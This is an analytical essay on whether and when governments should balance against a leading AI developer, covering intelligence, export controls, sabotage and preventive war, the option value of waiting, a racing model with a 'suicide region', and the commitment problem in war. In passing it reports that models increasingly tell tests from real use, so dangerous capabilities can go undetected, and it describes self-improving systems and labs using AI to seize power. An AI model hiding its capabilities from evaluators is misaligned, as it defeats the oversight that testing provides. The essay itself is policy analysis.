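# Should governments wait before balancing against a fast-advancing AI developer whose capabilities are unverified?

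## The choice: whom governments might balance against, by what means, and what they do not know

In international relations, balancing means preventing a rival from dominating by building up one's own strength, allying with others or restraining the rival. The usual target is a rising power, a state whose strength is growing faster than that of its competitors. Governments could often track such a state's rise because fleets and missile silos are large enough for spies to count. Advanced AI gives them much less to count. The most capable systems come from a few frontier developers, which are companies or state programmes that train AI at or near the highest level of capability that exists. A government that sees one of them pulling ahead, at home or abroad, has to decide how strongly and how soon to respond. It may spend heavily or start a conflict over a threat that did not exist if it acts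 too early, and it may no longer have an effective response if it waits too long.

In late 2026 the leading companies hold models stronger than the ones they have released. Outsiders can test the released models, within limits discussed later, but they know about the unreleased ones only what the company discloses and what intelligence services find out. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* notes that the strengths and weaknesses of new models are understood mainly inside the labs, so a dramatic breakthrough may catch a government unprepared. Foreign governments can see even less. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security figures, points out that an adversary may have essentially no way to see advances made inside a small datacentre. One interviewee, the retired general Jack Shanahan, described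 decision-makers torn between hearing that AI will end the human race and hearing that it cannot add four-digit numbers. The arithmetic example is years out of date, but officials still hear advice that conflicts nearly as much.

### Whom: a company, a state, or both

Textbook balancing is between states, but in AI the rising power is often a company. Private investment also far exceeds public spending. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of US government spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. The companies don't always do what their government wants. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while US forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. A foreign observer could take that episode as proof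 either that the company is independent or that the military already relies on it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives reasons to expect the second reading. The US government can buy strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent, and has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It may form closer ties with them later, and even if it doesn't, rivals may believe it has.

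There is some evidence for that last point. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 Columbia University dissertation, Xiao studied how the Chinese military reacted in 2016 to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Xiao assembled more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and applied the synthetic control method, which builds a weighted comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the event. Military publications on AI rose significantly after AlphaGo. A close reading of the texts supported the explanation that Chinese military researchers took DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American power. This inference is more striking because DeepMind was a London laboratory with an American owner, and its program played a board game. The rise in publications shows what military researchers found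 worth writing about, but not that China's leaders changed their plans.

American officials also have reason to treat Chinese companies and the Chinese state as one, because China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to move technologies such as AI quickly from civilian firms to the armed forces. Below, the leader (the side ahead in AI capability) and the follower (the side behind it) may therefore each be a company, a state, or a company and state that a rival sees as one. A government can also be the follower to a company on its own soil. Segal raises the possibility that labs with superintelligent systems could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. A government has legal powers over domestic companies that it lacks abroad, which a later section covers.

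### By what means: from watching to striking

Waiting is a matter of degree, because a government can hold back some responses while it carries out others. From mildest to harshest, the main ones are:

1. **Gathering intelligence.** The government estimates the rival's chips, electricity use, staff and unreleased models, from open sources or through espionage.
2. **Hardening defences.** It makes its networks, forces and infrastructure more difficult to attack, whoever the attacker turns out to be. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose something of this kind for the United States: making the AI ecosystem more resilient, as an alternative to an all-out race.
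3. **Catching up.** It builds computing capacity, recruits researchers and supports developers of its own. Few can do this at the frontier. In May 2025, by Segal's figures, the United States had about 75% of the world's capacity in clusters of AI processors and China about 15%.
4. **Trade controls.** It denies the rival key inputs. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, though The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports growing awareness that smuggling and rented computing power abroad weaken the controls.
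5. **Coalitions.** It joins with other governments to pool resources, set common rules and penalise those who break them.
6. **Sabotage.** It covertly damages the rival's software, training runs or datacentres, most likely by cyberattack.
7. **Force.** It threatens or carries out military strikes.

Sabotage and force are preventive when a government uses them to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. They are also the hardest measures to reverse, because a government cannot undo an air strike the way it can end an intelligence programme.

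The measures on this list differ in more than severity. Coalitions and chip factories are fairly mild measures, but they take years to build, so a government that postpones them may not have them when it needs them. A mild step can also provoke a harsh one. Xiao argues, from a game-theoretic model and several cases, that states often impose economic sanctions when their leverage is about to erode, so that an attempt at technological independence can bring on coercion. Miles Brundage, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), favours graded responses with clearly specified triggers, from conditions on chip exports through embargoes to the threat of military action. He distinguishes a threat tied to the breach of an agreed safety standard from a pre-emptive strike, which becomes tempting partly because no such standard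 exists.

### What a government does not know

Governments making this choice face three unknowns. The first is capability, or what the developer's systems, including unreleased ones, can do now. The second is whether that capability would yield a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The third is intention, or what the holder would want to do with that advantage. Good evidence on one can leave the others unresolved. A government could read every internal test result of a rival lab and still not know whether the model would help find submarines, or whether the rival's leaders would exploit that ability. Intention is also uncertain because of the commitment problem, which is that a rising side with modest aims now cannot easily bind itself not to exploit its greater strength later.

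Models of such choices start from a prior belief, the probability that the government assigns before the latest evidence arrives. Suppose the government thinks there is a 20% chance that a foreign developer has secretly built a system that can do most AI research by itself. The developer, which used to publish test results every few months, then goes silent. The government thinks a developer with such a system would go silent 60% of the time, and one without it 20% of the time. The probability that the developer has the system and goes silent is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the probability that it lacks the system and goes silent is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. By Bayes' rule, the updated belief is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16), or about 43%. The belief moves less if the two kinds of developer behave more alike. If ordinary commercial secrecy would lead half of the developers without the system to stop publishing,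 the same silence would raise the government's belief only to 23%.

The 43% estimate concerns only capability. Suppose the government also thinks there is a 10% chance that such a system would bring a decisive advantage, and a 30% chance that the holder would then use it against this government. If the silence changes neither figure, it raises the chance of the feared outcome from 0.6% to about 1.3%. Suppose too that this outcome would mean a loss of 100 units, and that a hardening programme would cost 0.5 units and halve the loss. Before the silence, hardening would have prevented an average loss of 0.3 units, which is less than it costs. After the silence, it prevents about 0.64 units, which is more than it costs. A preventive war that meant a loss of 30 units would be far worse than doing nothing in both cases, even if it removed the danger completely. All these figures are invented, and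 real governments would struggle to defend any of them. But the general pattern does not depend on them, because evidence far too weak to justify force can be enough to justify an inexpensive precaution.

In game theory, a player's type is a fact about it that the others cannot see, such as whether it has the system or whether its aims are limited. The arithmetic does not account for the developer's ability to respond to being watched. If a developer with a secret system learns that silence causes alarm, it may keep publishing dull results, and then the 60% is wrong. Analysts therefore look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own, and each player's beliefs fit what the others are doing.

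In a simple case from Pruet and colleagues, a leader can race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity, and a follower that will always be behind can attack the leader's AI programme or wait. If AI brings its benefits gradually, the follower loses more by attacking than by waiting, so the leader can keep racing while the follower keeps waiting. If AI brings a decisive advantage abruptly, the follower may lose more by waiting, and that combination is no longer stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise models the contest between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions.

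### Whether a decisive advantage is possible, and why belief in it matters anyway

Much therefore depends on the 10% figure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is among those who would put it far higher. In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress becomes explosive, and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

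The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, thinks this unlikely. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which is why North Korea, despite its tiny economy, is quite secure against invasion. To escape that threat, a leader would need either a first strike that destroys nearly all of the other side's weapons or an almost perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. If the strike depended on only a thousand independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, it would succeed about 37% of the time. Backup systems would improve those odds, but the attacker could not be sure by how much. The defender can meanwhile add decoys, move its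 forces at random or smuggle weapons in by routes that no missile shield covers. Even if only 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal survived, it could still do vast damage to the United States, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* makes the opposing case, which depends more on production than on clever plans. It argues that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then build the means for a disarming strike faster than a follower could build countermeasures. The disagreement is largely about relative speed, which depends on the size of the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that a very advanced system might let its developer dominate a rival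 with today's AI but give no decisive advantage over a rival only slightly behind.

Fearon argues persuasively against the idea that AI could bring sudden and total mastery over a state with well-protected nuclear forces. His argument is much less reassuring for governments without such forces, because he accepts that AI could make conventional operations against non-nuclear opponents more effective. Nuclear weapons also do not help a government against a company in its own capital.

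Even if a decisive advantage is impossible, governments will act on what they believe. Patell and Guest, who doubt that one is achievable, warn that a rival may still be tempted into preventive conflict if it thinks its survival is threatened. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fear affects the leader too. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet people still talk of China catching up and worry that it has a secret advantage the benchmarks miss. On Qian's account, the size of the lead Americans want depends more on perceived threat than on measured capability.

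None of this makes preventive war likely. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt it: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. Disbelief seems the least likely of these obstacles to last, now that an American president declares that whoever wins AI wins. The nuclear danger is a stronger deterrent, but Rendall and colleagues think a state might run that risk, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, especially if a rival's AI systems were evidently improving themselves at explosive speed.

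## When waiting for better information is worth its cost

The hardening example in the previous section compared acting at once with never acting, but a government can often gather evidence before it decides. The option value of waiting is what it gains by postponing a costly step until it knows more. Economists developed the idea for decisions about land and factories, where no rival was trying to get ahead.

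### Land, factories and pollution

The idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Arrow and Fisher (1974). Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model in its simplest form. A planner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the planner learns its benefits only at the start of the second period. Suppose the second-period benefit is equally likely to be +10 or −10. The average is zero, but a planner who waits can develop the land only if the benefit is +10, which gives an expected benefit of 5. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, including himself, used the average.

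Twenty years after the land model, Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to firms in *Investment under Uncertainty*. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build. It would earn 10 this year and then, with equal chances, either 15 or 5 in every later year. At a discount rate of 10%, building now is worth 10 + 100 − 100 = 10 on average. If the firm waits a year, it loses this year's earnings but builds only if it learns that the factory will earn 15 a year. It then makes 15 + 150 − 100 = 65 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worth about 29.5 on average in today's money. Waiting is therefore worth almost three times as much as building now, even though building now is profitable on average.

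According to the OECD, such cases share uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Fisher notes that postponing has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. The step must also be hard to undo, since a firm that could sell its factory for what it paid would build now and sell if the news was bad. Both examples also assume that the opportunity will remain next year, but a government facing a frontier developer cannot assume that a late response will still work.

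Irreversibility can also favour acting early. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) points out that permanent damage to an ecosystem is a reason to act sooner, even though money sunk in pollution controls is a reason to wait. In one version of his model, the harm from each unit of pollution drifts randomly, and a policy ends emissions for good. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a government would adopt the policy as soon as the expected harm from further emissions matched the cost of stopping them. Because the cost is sunk and the future harm uncertain, Pindyck finds that the government should wait until the expected harm is γ / (γ − 1) times the cost, where γ falls towards 1 as uncertainty grows. If the harm has no trend and the discount rate is 4%, this multiple is 2 at an annual volatility of 20% and about 3.7 at 40%.

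Those are strong reasons for delay, but they come from Pindyck's model, in which harm builds up slowly and a late policy still stops all further emissions. A late response to a decisive strategic advantage might not prevent any further harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer will gain a decisive advantage, and that leaving the advantage unanswered would mean a loss of 100 units. Acting now costs 20 units and always works. Acting later costs 30 units and works 80% of the time. These figures are invented, and 30% is far above the roughly 4% that the previous section's invented figures gave for the same danger. At 4%, the average loss would be only 4 units, so spending 20 to avert it would make no sense.

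At 0.3, never acting costs 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, so acting now is better than ignoring the problem. Now suppose the government can wait for a test that is always right. If there is no threat, it pays nothing. If there is one, it pays 30 for the late response, which fails 20% of the time and so brings a further average loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. The average cost of waiting is:

0.3 × (30 + 20) = 15

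The government should wait. It saves 5 units compared with acting now, and that 5 is the option value of waiting.

The information itself is worth 15. If the government waited and learned nothing, its best choice would be never to act, with a loss of 30, and the test halves that loss. Fisher presents Arrow and Fisher's measure (15 here) and Dixit and Pindyck's (5 here) as formally equivalent. They are equal when the decision-maker would wait even without the prospect of learning. Here the government would otherwise act at once, so the measures differ, and the choice between waiting and acting depends on the smaller one.

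If late action works only half the time, its average further loss rises to 50, and waiting costs:

0.3 × (30 + 50) = 24

In this case the government should act at once, even though the test is still perfect. Acting at once and waiting are equally good when late action works about 63% of the time.

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose late action again works 80% of the time and the government acts only when the test indicates a threat, but the test detects only 70% of real threats and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases.

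| Outcome | Probability | Cost if it happens | Contribution to average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat, detected | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 30 + 20 = 50 | 10.5 |
| Real threat, missed | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 100 | 9.0 |
| No threat, false alarm | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 30 | 2.1 |
| No threat, no alarm | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | | **21.6** |

Waiting costs 21.6 and acting now costs 20, so the government should act now, but the margin is thin. Waiting would be the better choice again if acting now cost 22, or if the chance of a threat were 25% instead of 30%.

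The estimate of 20 therefore matters as much as the estimate of 100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, notes that the harm from doing too little is vivid and easy to attribute, while the harm from premature measures is often diffuse and delayed. Nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. The study adds that an appeal to catastrophic risk can justify almost any level of precaution. A government that overestimates the harm from the catastrophe and underestimates the harm from its own measures will act too early.

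The example also assumes that the government can wait safely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) drops that assumption for a related choice, whether to pause AI development for safety research now or later. It holds that postponement is worthwhile only if the extra protection later outweighs both the protection forgone in the meantime and any added exposure during the pause. Suppose that a real threat has a one-in-five chance of doing its damage before the perfect test is finished. With late action at 80%, the expected loss from waiting is then 0.3 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50) = 18, and most of the option value is gone. If the chance is above one in three, acting now has the lower expected loss.

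### The "suicide region": why a race can destroy the value of waiting

So far we have assumed that the developer does not respond to what the government does. But when two states are racing, each has to consider what the other will do before holding back. Earlier work on research races found that competitors may rush, but that enough uncertainty can lead them all to delay. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a large enough danger will not lead states to delay in an AI race, though many people expect it to.

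Tan's model has two identical states that are each trying to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. If the AGI is safe, the first state to deploy it takes most or all of the value. If it is unsafe, both states suffer the same catastrophe. The chance that it is safe rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. The payoffs are:

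First to deploy: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Second: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

Here V is the value of a safe AGI, S the share of that value that goes to the second state, π the chance that the AGI is safe, D the harm a catastrophe does to each state, and I the cost of deploying.

If V = 25, S = 0, π = 0.8, D = 100 and I = 10, the first state gets 20 − 20 − 10 = −10 and the second gets −20. Both lose, but going first is better by 10. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the payoffs become −190 and −200, and going first is still better by 10. The expected harm from catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

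A state prefers going first to going second once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S) × π), which is 12.5 here. Deploying has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π), which is 37.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the suicide region, where each state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. Raising D to 1,000 moves the upper end of this range to 262.5 and leaves the lower end unchanged. At the original D, a planner who counted both states' losses would want to wait until V reached 62.5.

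Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its own ability to retaliate is credible. The damage from nuclear war then lowers only the attacker's payoff, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive. In the AGI model, holding back does not protect a state from the other side's mistake.

Fear of catastrophe can make a state more eager to build AGI before a rival it considers careless. Suppose each state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 70% chance. Letting the rival go first then looks 10 units worse, and the lower threshold falls from 12.5 to zero.

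### What carries the result

Much of Tan's result depends on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If the second state received 40% of the value in the example, the lower threshold would rise to 62.5, the point at which the planner would deploy. Tan therefore favours agreements to share the gains. He also proposes a deposit that a state would lose if it deployed an uncertified system, but he accepts that nobody could post the amount needed to close the gap completely, which is twice D. Fearon and *Against racing to AGI* raise doubts about a decisive advantage, and these also weaken Tan's result. By contrast, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues, much as Aschenbrenner does, that AI systems that improve their successors would magnify a lead of a few months.

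The disaster must also harm both states equally. If a state could shield itself from half the damage of a rival's failed system, it would lose 10 instead of 20 by going second in the example, the same as by going first. With more protection than that, it would prefer to let the rival go first. Hardening could therefore make restraint more attractive, provided it can reduce the damage from some AI disasters.

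Tan compares only going first with going second, which assumes that somebody always deploys. This assumption is less visible but matters at least as much. If neither state deploys, neither loses anything for the moment. Suppose a state thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will deploy if it holds back. Its expected loss from holding back is then 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is less than the 10 it would lose by going first. With these numbers, it should hold back whenever that chance is below 50%. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, it should hold back unless it is at least 95% sure that the rival will deploy. So a greater danger does favour restraint, as long as each side has some doubt that the other will deploy.

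Tan does not estimate the value of the option to wait, leaving that to future research. He also discusses an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in his the race is under way and each side takes the other's acceleration as given. That may accurately describe the United States and China, but it is a judgement about what the two expect of each other and does not follow from the cancellation. The earlier model also concerns deploying one's own AGI, so it bears much more on whether a government should race to catch up than on whether it should postpone export controls or better defences.

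### Monitoring and warning shots in the model

Uncertainty about how close a rival is to deployment adds to the pressure to deploy early. According to Tan, reliable monitoring can reduce that pressure in the early stages. If it shows that the rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can act as though it had no competitor and wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right. Near the end, monitoring can increase the pressure, because a follower that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan proposes combining monitoring with an agreement to share the gains, so that coming second is no longer ruinous. The follower can rush only if it has a system it can deploy in time, and a follower a year behind may not.

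Tan also doubts that warning shots, meaning AI disasters serious enough to alarm governments but not to destroy them, would change the race much unless they led governments to adopt liability or sharing rules. He argues that they would raise estimates of D, which cancels out. This seems too pessimistic even within his own model, because an accident could also lead both sides to think their systems are less likely to be safe. If their estimate of π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the lower threshold would double from 12.5 to 25. States would still deploy too early by the planner's standard, but later than before.

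### Whether the evidence would arrive in time

The worked example assumes that the test produces a result while a late response can still work. Some advocates of shared international AI development reject that assumption because they expect states to recognise a decisive capability only in hindsight.

The case against waiting has a fair amount of support. Sarma and colleagues at RAND observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and surpassed benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their significance at the time. Because the disagreement may last until events settle it, the researchers conclude that waiting for consensus is not viable.

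Direct tests of models have also become less reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. In the worked example, that means more missed threats, each counted as a loss of 100. A developer that deliberately concealed its results, which a later section discusses, would cause still more. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and acting late may leave society exposed.

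Statistical monitoring may give earlier notice that AI progress is accelerating. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale and tested how soon an observer would notice if progress suddenly doubled in speed. In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months when all models sped up. It also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions.

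Suppose a test detected every real threat but had that 38% rate of false alarms. In the worked example, the expected loss from waiting would be 15 + 0.7 × 0.38 × 30, or about 23, so the government should act now. With the 14% rate, the expected loss would be about 18. Ho and colleagues recommend investigating further after an alarm, which would incur a much smaller loss than acting on it.

When applied to real data, the method found that progress sped up in April 2024 to 1.95 times the earlier rate. Someone who extrapolated the trend that September would still have slightly underestimated the following year's models. The change was therefore clearer in hindsight, though nobody was running this detector at the time. Faster progress on public benchmarks also falls far short of a decisive advantage, and these data exclude unreleased models.

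The claim about hindsight is probably right about the exact moment when a capability becomes decisive, but a government can decide without identifying that moment. It needs evidence strong enough to change its decision while a late response still has a good chance of working. Suppose that evidence improves with time, late action becomes less effective, and false alarms stay at 10%. With the other figures unchanged, the invented values below show how the cost of waiting might change.

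| Months waited | Real threats detected | Late action works | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 22.4 |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 17.7 |
| 6 | 90% | 70% | 21.3 |
| 12 | 98% | 40% | 29.2 |

The loss from acting now is still 20, so waiting three months is better than acting now, but waiting a year is worse. By the twelfth month, the government knows almost everything about the developer's capabilities but has few ways left to respond. The useful waiting period might be short for AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that self-improving systems could bring larger jumps with each release, which would leave society no chance to learn from systems of intermediate power.

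A government may also learn very little just by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, in which developers discover what a technology does by scaling it up. If the important evidence comes from scaling, a government that waits for it lets the developer get closer to the capability the government fears. They propose a speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, which the regulator revises as it learns. They prove that in their model such a limit gives the best worst-case result whatever the developer privately learns. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would still have reason to follow later. Limiting progress now also keeps open the option of halting it later. The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, which a government might be able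 to do at home but cannot do in a rival's country.

When the developer is abroad, a government has more influence over how well its own late response would work. Sarma and colleagues want security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines because they think being unprepared for a dangerous capability is far worse than building the means to evaluate it too soon. Suppose 2 units of preparation kept late action 90% effective at six months instead of 70%. Waiting six months would then cost 17.9, including the preparation, and would again cost less than acting now. But some preparations take years, and Sarma and colleagues warn that many would not be ready under the shortest timelines. They therefore advise starting immediately with those that governments can complete quickly.

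## Why a fast-growing lead can make waiting dangerous even when nothing is hidden

The government in the last section waited because it expected to learn something. Suppose instead that it already knows how capable its rival is, how fast the rival is growing and what the rival wants, and that the rival knows as much about it. Waiting can still be dangerous, because the rival will later bargain from a stronger position and cannot make a binding promise not to use that strength.

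### The commitment problem

Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to settle. The first is that they may hide their strength or resolve and have reasons to bluff about it. The second, called the commitment problem, is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement, even when nothing is hidden and both can see what it should be.

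The argument for preventive war assumes that power will shift from one side to the other and that nobody enforces promises between states, so the side that grows stronger will renegotiate. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) makes explicit a further premise, that a state can fight now to lock in a share of what is at stake at today's odds, though the fighting wastes some of it. Powell finds the same structure in models of coups and civil wars.

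In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace" it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. His main example is 1914. German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power, which would have let Russia push harder in the Balkans even if it never attacked anyone. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but once it was stronger, Austria would have given way and Russia would have taken advantage. Fearon does not think this caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk that it wouldn't.

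### A two-year example

Suppose two states, a leader and a follower, divide something worth 1 unit a year for two years. The follower is still militarily stronger. If it goes to war now, it gets 0.7 a year, the leader gets 0.1, and the war destroys the other 0.2. Over two years, war is worth 1.4 to the follower and 0.2 to the leader.

Now suppose the leader will be able to secure 0.8 in the second year if there is no war. The most it can offer is everything in the first year, so peace gives the follower at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Fighting is worth 1.4, so the follower fights. If the leader could secure only 0.5, peace would give the follower up to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and it would do better to wait. The two choices are equally good when the leader can secure 0.6.

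In the first case, a settlement that gave the follower 1.5 and the leader 0.5 would leave both better off than war. But to reach that split, even if the follower received everything in the first year, the leader would have to hand over 0.5 in the second year, when it could take 0.8 and nobody could stop it.

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the shift in power within one period exceeds what the two sides would lose by fighting. Here that loss is 0.4. The amount the leader can secure rises from 0.2 to 0.8, a shift of 0.6, so there is war. In the peaceful case, it rises by only 0.3.

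MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of lecture slides, derives the same break-even point from the chances of victory. When both years count equally, the follower fights if the leader's chance of winning will more than double, for instance from 0.3 to above 0.6. The cost of war doesn't affect this threshold. A follower that fights now bears that cost, and one that waits loses the same amount in bargaining, because the stronger leader later demands so much that the follower does no better than it would by fighting.

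### How much damage is enough to deter

Whether the cost of war deters a preventive attack depends on how the model treats it. Fearon lets the two sides bargain for ever and charges each a one-off cost for fighting. The declining state attacks when

δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the damage war does to the declining state, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the declining state gives to next year relative to this one. If δ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.3 and the damage equals a full year of everything in dispute, the declining state would attack to prevent the rising state's chance of winning from increasing to just 0.35. It suffers the damage once and keeps whatever it wins for good, so even a large amount of damage does little to deter it.

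Powell thinks it is more natural to assume that war permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefits. In that case, for governments that value the future almost as much as the present, attacking makes sense only if the leader's chance of winning will otherwise rise by more than d / (1 − d).

| Share of the stakes that war destroys | Rise in the leader's chance of winning that would justify attack |
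|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | more than 11 |
| 20% | more than 25 |
| One third | more than 50 |
| 50% or more | no rise is large enough |

A war between nuclear powers probably belongs in the bottom row. A cyberattack on a datacentre might belong near the top, at least if the victim does not escalate. So a follower could have a case for sabotaging a leader's AI programme even if it has none for bombing it.

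Attacks that take few resources, however, tend not to meet another premise of the argument, because very little of what they gain lasts. Suppose the follower's attack gained it 0.7 this year, but the leader still became strong enough to secure 0.8 the next year, leaving the follower 0.2. The attack would be worth 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, less than the 1.2 the follower can get from peace. An attack that only delayed the leader would be worth something in between, and the follower would face much the same choice again once the delay ended.

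### Bargaining over power itself

If a shift in power makes war likely, the rising state has a reason to limit the shift. Fearon himself noted this, citing the old European custom of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory let others gain some too. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proves that war never occurs in a model where two states can divide military resources as well as benefits, however large or sudden the shift would otherwise have been.

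In the example above, the leader could give up enough capability that it could secure only 0.6 in the second year. It would then get 0.6 from peace instead of 0.2 from war. States have made deals like this. The Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba before they could change the balance, and in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. But in one of Chadefaux's examples, France ordered its troops along the German border to withdraw ten kilometres on 30 July 1914, and the two countries were at war within days.

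Chadefaux also lists obstacles that can make such deals not worth making. A leader that weakens itself to reassure one rival may expose itself to another rival. Domestic politics and differences in patience between the two sides can also be obstacles.

The most important obstacle for AI is that it has uses besides war, which the basic model leaves out. An AI developer's chips also run its business, and the same AI system may design drugs and find flaws in military software. Missile limits never required anyone to give up billions of dollars a year in revenue. In the example, the leader gains 0.4 by accepting the cap instead of a war, so it should refuse the cap if it would lose more than that in commerce and science.

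Bargaining can also be harder when the resources at stake would strengthen whoever gets them. Fearon describes how Finland refused in 1939 to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to press for more. A government that relaxed its chip controls in exchange for a promise would similarly worry that the other side would use the chips to press for more. Powell shows that concessions need not lead to war if each shifts the balance of power only a little, but a concession that shifts it a long way at once is dangerous.

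### Paying the leader not to arm

The follower can also act first by offering the leader concessions in return for restraint. In a grand bargain, the declining side concedes more than it has to and renews the offer every year as long as the rising side stops building up its strength.

Suppose the two sides are disputing a prize worth 1 a year, the follower would win a war with 70% probability, war would cost each side 0.1 a year, and each round of arming would add 10 percentage points to the leader's chances. War now is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a year to the follower. If the leader armed once and then had to fight, it would get 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 a year, minus what it spent on arming. Any deal that gives the leader between 0.3 and 0.4 a year is therefore better for both than a war. The Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907 somewhat resembles such a deal. After decades of piecemeal concessions, and with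 new railways about to let Russia move a large army towards India, Britain settled the disputes over Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet together.

The deal holds only if the follower would still want to fight after the leader broke it. The follower would want to if each breach shifted power slightly and many more shifts were to come, because fighting could still prevent much of the change. If a single breach completed the shift, the leader would know that the follower had no reason left to fight. The deal therefore suits AI progress that comes in many moderate steps. If a few months of secret self-improvement could decide the contest, the follower would need to detect the breach before it gave the leader a decisive advantage.

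Much of a leader's growth in AI comes from companies improving their models to win customers, which is not arming in the usual sense. A grand bargain would therefore have to restrain ordinary business.

### Why a slow shift may be enough

Even when a shift in power is too slow to justify war in any one year, the total shift can still justify it. A government therefore can't relax just because the pace is moderate.

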